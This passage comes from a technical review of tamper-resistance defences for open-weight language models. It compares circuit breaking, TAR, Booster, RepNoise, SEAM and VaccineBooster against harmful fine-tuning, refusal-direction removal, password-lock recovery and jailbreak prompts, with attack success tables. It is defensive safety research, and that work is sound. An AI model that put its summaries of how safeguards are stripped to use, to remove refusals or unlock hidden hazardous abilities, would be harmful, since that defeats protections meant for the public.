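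They then applied circuit breaking to a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The activation attack now recovered −11%, meaning it made the model slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

Even if we accept this result, it doesn't show that robustness to bounded activation perturbations implies robustness to fine-tuning, because some models can have both kinds of robustness while others have only one. The result would count against the stronger claim that fine-tuning always defeats a defence that works on activations.

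It is uncertain whether the model was robust in either sense. Le and colleagues tested only fixed changes to the activations, and acknowledge that attacks tailored to each input have broken circuit breakers before. They also attacked a circuit-broken model that another group had released. The activation attack seemed to recover 89% of that model's hidden ability when they looked only at the choice of answer, but much of the model's text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they required coherent answers.

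The budget for the fine-tuning attack is a bigger problem, because Le and colleagues do not state how many examples or steps they used. The table lists the budgets of the other experiments for comparison:

| Experiment | Largest fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, unlearning | 20 steps on 2 examples |
| Che and colleagues, refusal | 16 steps on 64 examples |
| Che and colleagues, unlearning | 50 steps on 400 examples |
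| Hossain and colleagues | 1,024 steps on 1,350 examples |
| *Deep Ignorance* | About 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens |
| Le and colleagues, circuit breaking | Not stated |

In Che and colleagues' experiment, 50 or fewer steps of fine-tuning restored most of what circuit breaking had suppressed in a model five times as large as this one. The smaller model may have resisted fine-tuning because it combined circuit breaking with the password lock, or because the fine-tuning run was too short or had poor settings.

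Circuit breaking had also left the hidden ability intact. With the password, the model's accuracy stayed within 4 points of the base model's. When Le and colleagues removed the LoRA matrices that circuit breaking had trained, the ordinary password lock returned, and fine-tuning can open that lock completely. If those matrices add BA to the weights, the low-rank update Δθ = −BA removes the defence. An attacker who received only the combined weights would not know BA and would have to find a suitable update by training. The fine-tuning run did not find one, but a longer or better-tuned run might.

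## Training against weight changes instead

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for activation shifts while its weights stay fixed. A developer worried about fine-tuning could instead simulate fine-tuning during training. The simulated runs would produce the same kinds of drift, downstream changes and shifts at answer positions as real fine-tuning, so the developer would no longer have to assume that these stay within limits. The developer would still have to assume that the simulated runs include the most damaging ones an attacker could carry out within the budget, and that protection against them extends to runs that nobody simulated.

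### How TAR simulates fine-tuning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), which puts simulated attacks inside the training loop. For unlearning, TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. It then repeats three steps, 750 times in the main experiments:

1. Starting from the current weights θ, fine-tune the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
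2. At intervals along this run, measure how unsafe the model has become on separate data, and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
3. Go back to θ and apply those gradients there, along with another gradient that preserves ordinary abilities.

Write A(θ) = θ + Δθ for the weights that a simulated attack A reaches. The objective is

min over θ of λ · [ average over A of L_TR(A(θ)) ] + L_retain(θ)

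where L_TR measures how unsafe the attacked model is, L_retain measures damage to ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between them. LAT has a maximum over perturbations δ in a ball where TAR has an average over training runs. The number of steps and the learning rate limit Δθ, not a radius, and Δθ changes the layers on both sides of any split. However, an average can be low even if one of the attacks succeeds.

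In LAT, the attacker controls δ and the defender controls θ. Tsai and colleagues point out that min-max training is less straightforward when both sides change the weights. An exact gradient for TAR would have to account for how a small change in θ alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR ignores this effect and treats Δθ as a constant. LAT also holds δ constant during the weight update, but this is better justified because, if δ is the worst perturbation, it gives the correct gradient under mild conditions. That justification doesn't apply to TAR, because its simulated attacker doesn't maximise the loss that the defender minimises.

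The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When TAR's developers rewarded a high loss on hazardous text, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, worked better and eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated run. For refusals, the developers used a loss that favours refusing over answering.

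"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without unlearning, against 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each. Average accuracy on the WMDP biology questions afterwards was 35.2% with TAR, 64.9% with RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR's protection therefore lasted well beyond the 64 steps simulated during training. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

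Without the initial safeguard, the model scored 47.3% on the hazardous questions before any attack and, oddly, only 35.5% on average after one. TAR's main loss is computed on the model after simulated fine-tuning, so it does little to make the released model safe. The attacks could lower the score because fine-tuning on hazardous text tends to damage a TAR model's general abilities as well.

### How Booster weakens a harmful update

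Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, propose a cheaper method that simulates a single step. The group includes all three of Vaccine's authors. Let L_safe be the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, L_harm the loss on harmful answers, and u the gradient of L_harm rescaled to length 1. Booster minimises

L_safe(θ) + λ · [ L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − αu) ]

The bracket is the amount by which one harmful step of length α would reduce the harmful loss. For small α, it is roughly α times the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster looks for weights around which the harmful loss is nearly flat. Each update combines three gradients:

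∇L_safe(θ) + λ · [ ∇L_harm(θ) − ∇L_harm(θ − αu) ]

As in TAR, this leaves out the effect of θ on the simulated step. Computing three gradients instead of one raised safety training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours.

TAR penalises how harmful the model is after an attack, while Booster penalises how much the harmful loss falls. The loss on harmful answers was 3.92 after ordinary safety training but only 1.74 after Booster, so Booster left those answers more probable. The attacker starts closer to the goal but progresses more slowly. When Huang and colleagues tried a loss more like TAR's, the model collapsed into repeating a single word.

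Booster resembles a one-step LAT in weight space, with its step size α in place of LAT's perturbation bound ε. But LAT trains the perturbed model to give safe answers, whereas Booster only penalizes the drop in harmful loss that the step causes. An attacker can also take many more steps than the one Booster simulates.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with each method, then fine-tuned it on a sentiment task with 10% harmful data. The table shows what share of the answers to 1,000 new requests were harmful.

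| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

With 1,000 examples or more, Booster protected the model much better than Vaccine. But the Booster model was as harmful after 2,000 examples as the ordinary model after 1,000, so the defence roughly doubled the data an attacker needed. The simulated step also used harmful examples from the same distribution as the attack, which favours the defender.

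The harmless examples, which made up 90% of the data in this test, may also have helped Booster. The attacks used a version of Adam, so shrinking every gradient in a purely harmful dataset by the same factor would barely change the training steps. But in a mixed dataset, larger gradients from harmless examples can outweigh small gradients from harmful ones.

Booster is also sensitive to its settings. After the standard attack, 8.3% of answers were harmful with α = 0.1, but 72.4% were harmful with α = 0.5, far worse than the 31.8% with no simulated step.

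### RepNoise and SEAM

RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave less information for an attacker to recover. It does this without simulating fine-tuning. In Huang and colleagues' standard test, RepNoise barely helped, with 32.1% of answers harmful compared with 33.7% for ordinary alignment.

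SEAM, a method from 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain, it trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. A small harmful step at learning rate η changes the loss on harmless text by about

−η · (g_harm · g_harmless)

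If the gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the harmless loss rises. An attacker should therefore end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is less capable.

### What the simulated runs leave out

The toy model that lost its refusal without any drift also illustrates the problem with simulating only a few training steps. It began to comply at the fifth step, so a defender who simulated three would find that it still refused.

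When TAR's developers compared simulations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations kept the attacker's loss high for longer. With 64-step simulations, protection was consistent for 500 steps of a real attack, but by 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the attacker's examples. A software fault initially hid this dependence because the test runs reused orders from training.

Longer simulations quickly require a lot of compute, because the defender runs a simulated attack at every update, while the attacker runs a real one only once. With 750 updates, 64-step simulations take 48,000 fine-tuning steps in total. Simulating 10,000-step attacks, the length of the longest ones in *Deep Ignorance*, would take 7.5 million.

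An attacker can also choose different data, learning rates and training methods. TAR trained its biology model against six simulated attackers, all of which updated every weight with the same optimiser at one of two learning rates. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that protection varied against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates outside the training range. A two-stage attack, which trained on ordinary and hazardous text in turn, broke earlier versions. Adding a two-stage attacker to the simulations lowered accuracy after attacks of this type from 58.7% to 29.7%, and lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. A developer can fix a weakness this way only after someone has found it.

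### Resistance at the cost of fluency

Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, including TAR. TAR's score on the biology test rose from 0.28 before any attack to 0.36 after the best tampering attack. This was the lowest post-attack score of the eight, and the next lowest was RMU's, at 0.57.

However, the TAR model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, which grades longer written answers and so measures fluency as well as knowledge. The original model scored 0.78. Because of this drop, Che and colleagues consider TAR's resistance to fine-tuning unremarkable. The TAR model's MMLU score was 0.54, close to what TAR's developers had measured on similar questions, so multiple-choice tests had not shown how much worse its writing had become.

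Poor fluency doesn't fully explain TAR's resistance to tampering. The gradient difference model wrote about as poorly, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, yet tampering raised its biology score to 0.67. TAR also doesn't block all learning. When its developers fine-tuned the biology model on economics texts, its economics accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous knowledge score rose by only 2 points. However, this was a gentle test because they used at most a tenth of a typical attack's learning rate. TAR can make harmful fine-tuning harder, but it leaves the model barely able to write, so a developer would have little reason to release it.

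### The May 2026 retest

Kuo and colleagues compared five defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and measured how often it then answered harmful requests:

| Defence | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 76.6% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% |
| SEAM | 73.4% |
| Booster | 71.8% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% |
| TAR | 50.4% |

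TAR did best, but half the attacks still succeeded. Kuo and colleagues trained it with simulated runs of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, to balance harmful compliance against unnecessary refusals, so longer simulations might have protected it better. Their TAR model also scored lower on MMLU, at 47.4% compared with 68.0% for the original model.

SEAM's result may be weak because most of the fine-tuning data was harmless. Training on that data could have repaired the damage that harmful steps are supposed to cause.

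More surprisingly, Vaccine, which perturbs activations, beat Booster, which simulates a weight change. Huang and colleagues had found that Booster did much better than Vaccine. Booster's sensitivity to its settings could explain much of the difference, since values that suit Llama-2-7B may not suit a newer model. The retest does not support a general rule that training against weight changes protects better than training against activation changes.

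Kuo and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the weights without fine-tuning, which has much the same effect as ablating it from the activations. The attack succeeded on 99% of prompts for the undefended model, 98% for SEAM, 83% for TAR and 79% for Vaccine. TAR's simulated attackers all fine-tune, so TAR never trains against this kind of edit. The exact figures are uncertain, because an attack counted as successful if any of many variants worked. With a different grader, the success rate against TAR was 26%.

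They then built a defence that simulates this edit during training. Used alone, it lowered the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's almost unchanged, at 76.8%. Training against the removal of one activation direction thus gave no measurable protection against fine-tuning. This result doesn't test robustness within an ε-ball, because the edit has no fixed length and still worked on most prompts. Combining the new defence with TAR lowered both success rates below those for TAR alone, but they were still high, at 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning.

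### Perturbing activations and weights together

Since Vaccine and Booster simulate different changes, a developer could use both. Huang and colleagues tried this in 2024, with a tenth of their usual safety data. Averaged over fine-tuning sets of 500 to 2,500 examples, 62.1% of answers were harmful with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both. The combination was better at every size, so activation perturbations probably helped, though much less than the weight-based term did. With 2,500 examples, 68.7% of the combined model's answers were still harmful.

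Akram and colleagues published a similar combination, VaccineBooster, in September 2026. Each training step computes Booster's two gradients on harmful data and restores the original weights. It then perturbs the attention outputs on a batch of safe answers and adds the resulting gradient to Booster's term. Each step takes roughly four times as much computation as a step of ordinary safety training.

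They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models on 500 harmful examples and tested each with ten prompts. Before fine-tuning, all the models refused every prompt. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's automated content filter, and lower is safer.

| Defence | Refusals after fine-tuning | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |
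| VaccineBooster, repeated | 40% | 0.329 |

Akram and colleagues suggest that activation perturbations make the content of answers less harmful, while the weight-based term preserves explicit refusals. They examined this by varying the strength of each separately. Raising the activation radius ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, while refusals stayed between 20% and 40%. Raising the weight of Booster's term, λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the score from 0.362 to 0.283, and refusals stayed between 30% and 40%.

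Both perturbations were therefore associated with safer content at their highest settings, but neither consistently affected refusals. The idea that Booster's term preserves refusals rests on the difference between 50% and 20%, or five answers against two. Akram and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, and it shrank to one answer in the repeated run.

The comparison is also uneven because its settings pair an unusually strong activation perturbation with a very weak weight-based term. VaccineBooster's default λ is 0.001, whereas Booster's is 5. In Huang and colleagues' tests, even λ = 0.1 left 25.6% of answers harmful, so a value a hundred times smaller may do almost nothing. VaccineBooster also gives each attention layer its own perturbation of length ρ, whereas Vaccine shares one radius among all of them. With ρ = 2 and 32 layers, VaccineBooster's combined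 perturbation length is 2 × √32 ≈ 11.3. Huang and colleagues' larger test is better evidence of what each term contributes.

### Weight robustness and input robustness

Training against weight changes might also make a model easier to attack in other ways. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 with eight sizes of weight perturbation, starting from zero. Small perturbations made the classifier more robust to altered images, but large ones made it less robust.

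Small weight perturbations helped mainly by preventing overfitting. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new images late in training. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy on attacked images peaked at 52.3% and ended at 45.1%. With a moderate weight perturbation, it peaked at 55.5% and ended at 54.6%. Whether the two kinds of robustness conflict therefore depends on the size of the perturbation, and a defence against fine-tuning has to withstand large weight changes.

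For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* measured the success of jailbreak prompts on three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after harmful fine-tuning:

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% |

Fine-tuning exactly reversed the defenses' ranking. Circuit breakers, which train on activations, protected best against prompt attacks and worst after fine-tuning, and TAR did the opposite. This fits the pattern in image classifiers, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. TAR's developers had trained their model for another 100 steps on ordinary conversations to restore its abilities, and this may have weakened its refusals, as even harmless fine-tuning can. An earlier TAR model for unlearning was also vulnerable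 to prompt attacks. Its developers traced this to hazardous text in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and the vulnerability disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained.

Other results don't show a consistent tradeoff. In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiment, the best input attack raised TAR's score by 1 point, compared with 8 for RMU. When Kuo and colleagues sent harmful requests without any attack, their TAR model complied more often than the original on one set of prompts (29% against 7%) and less often on another (5% against 13%). Unlike the image study, none of these experiments varied only the size of the simulated weight change, so they can't show whether language models face the same tradeoff.
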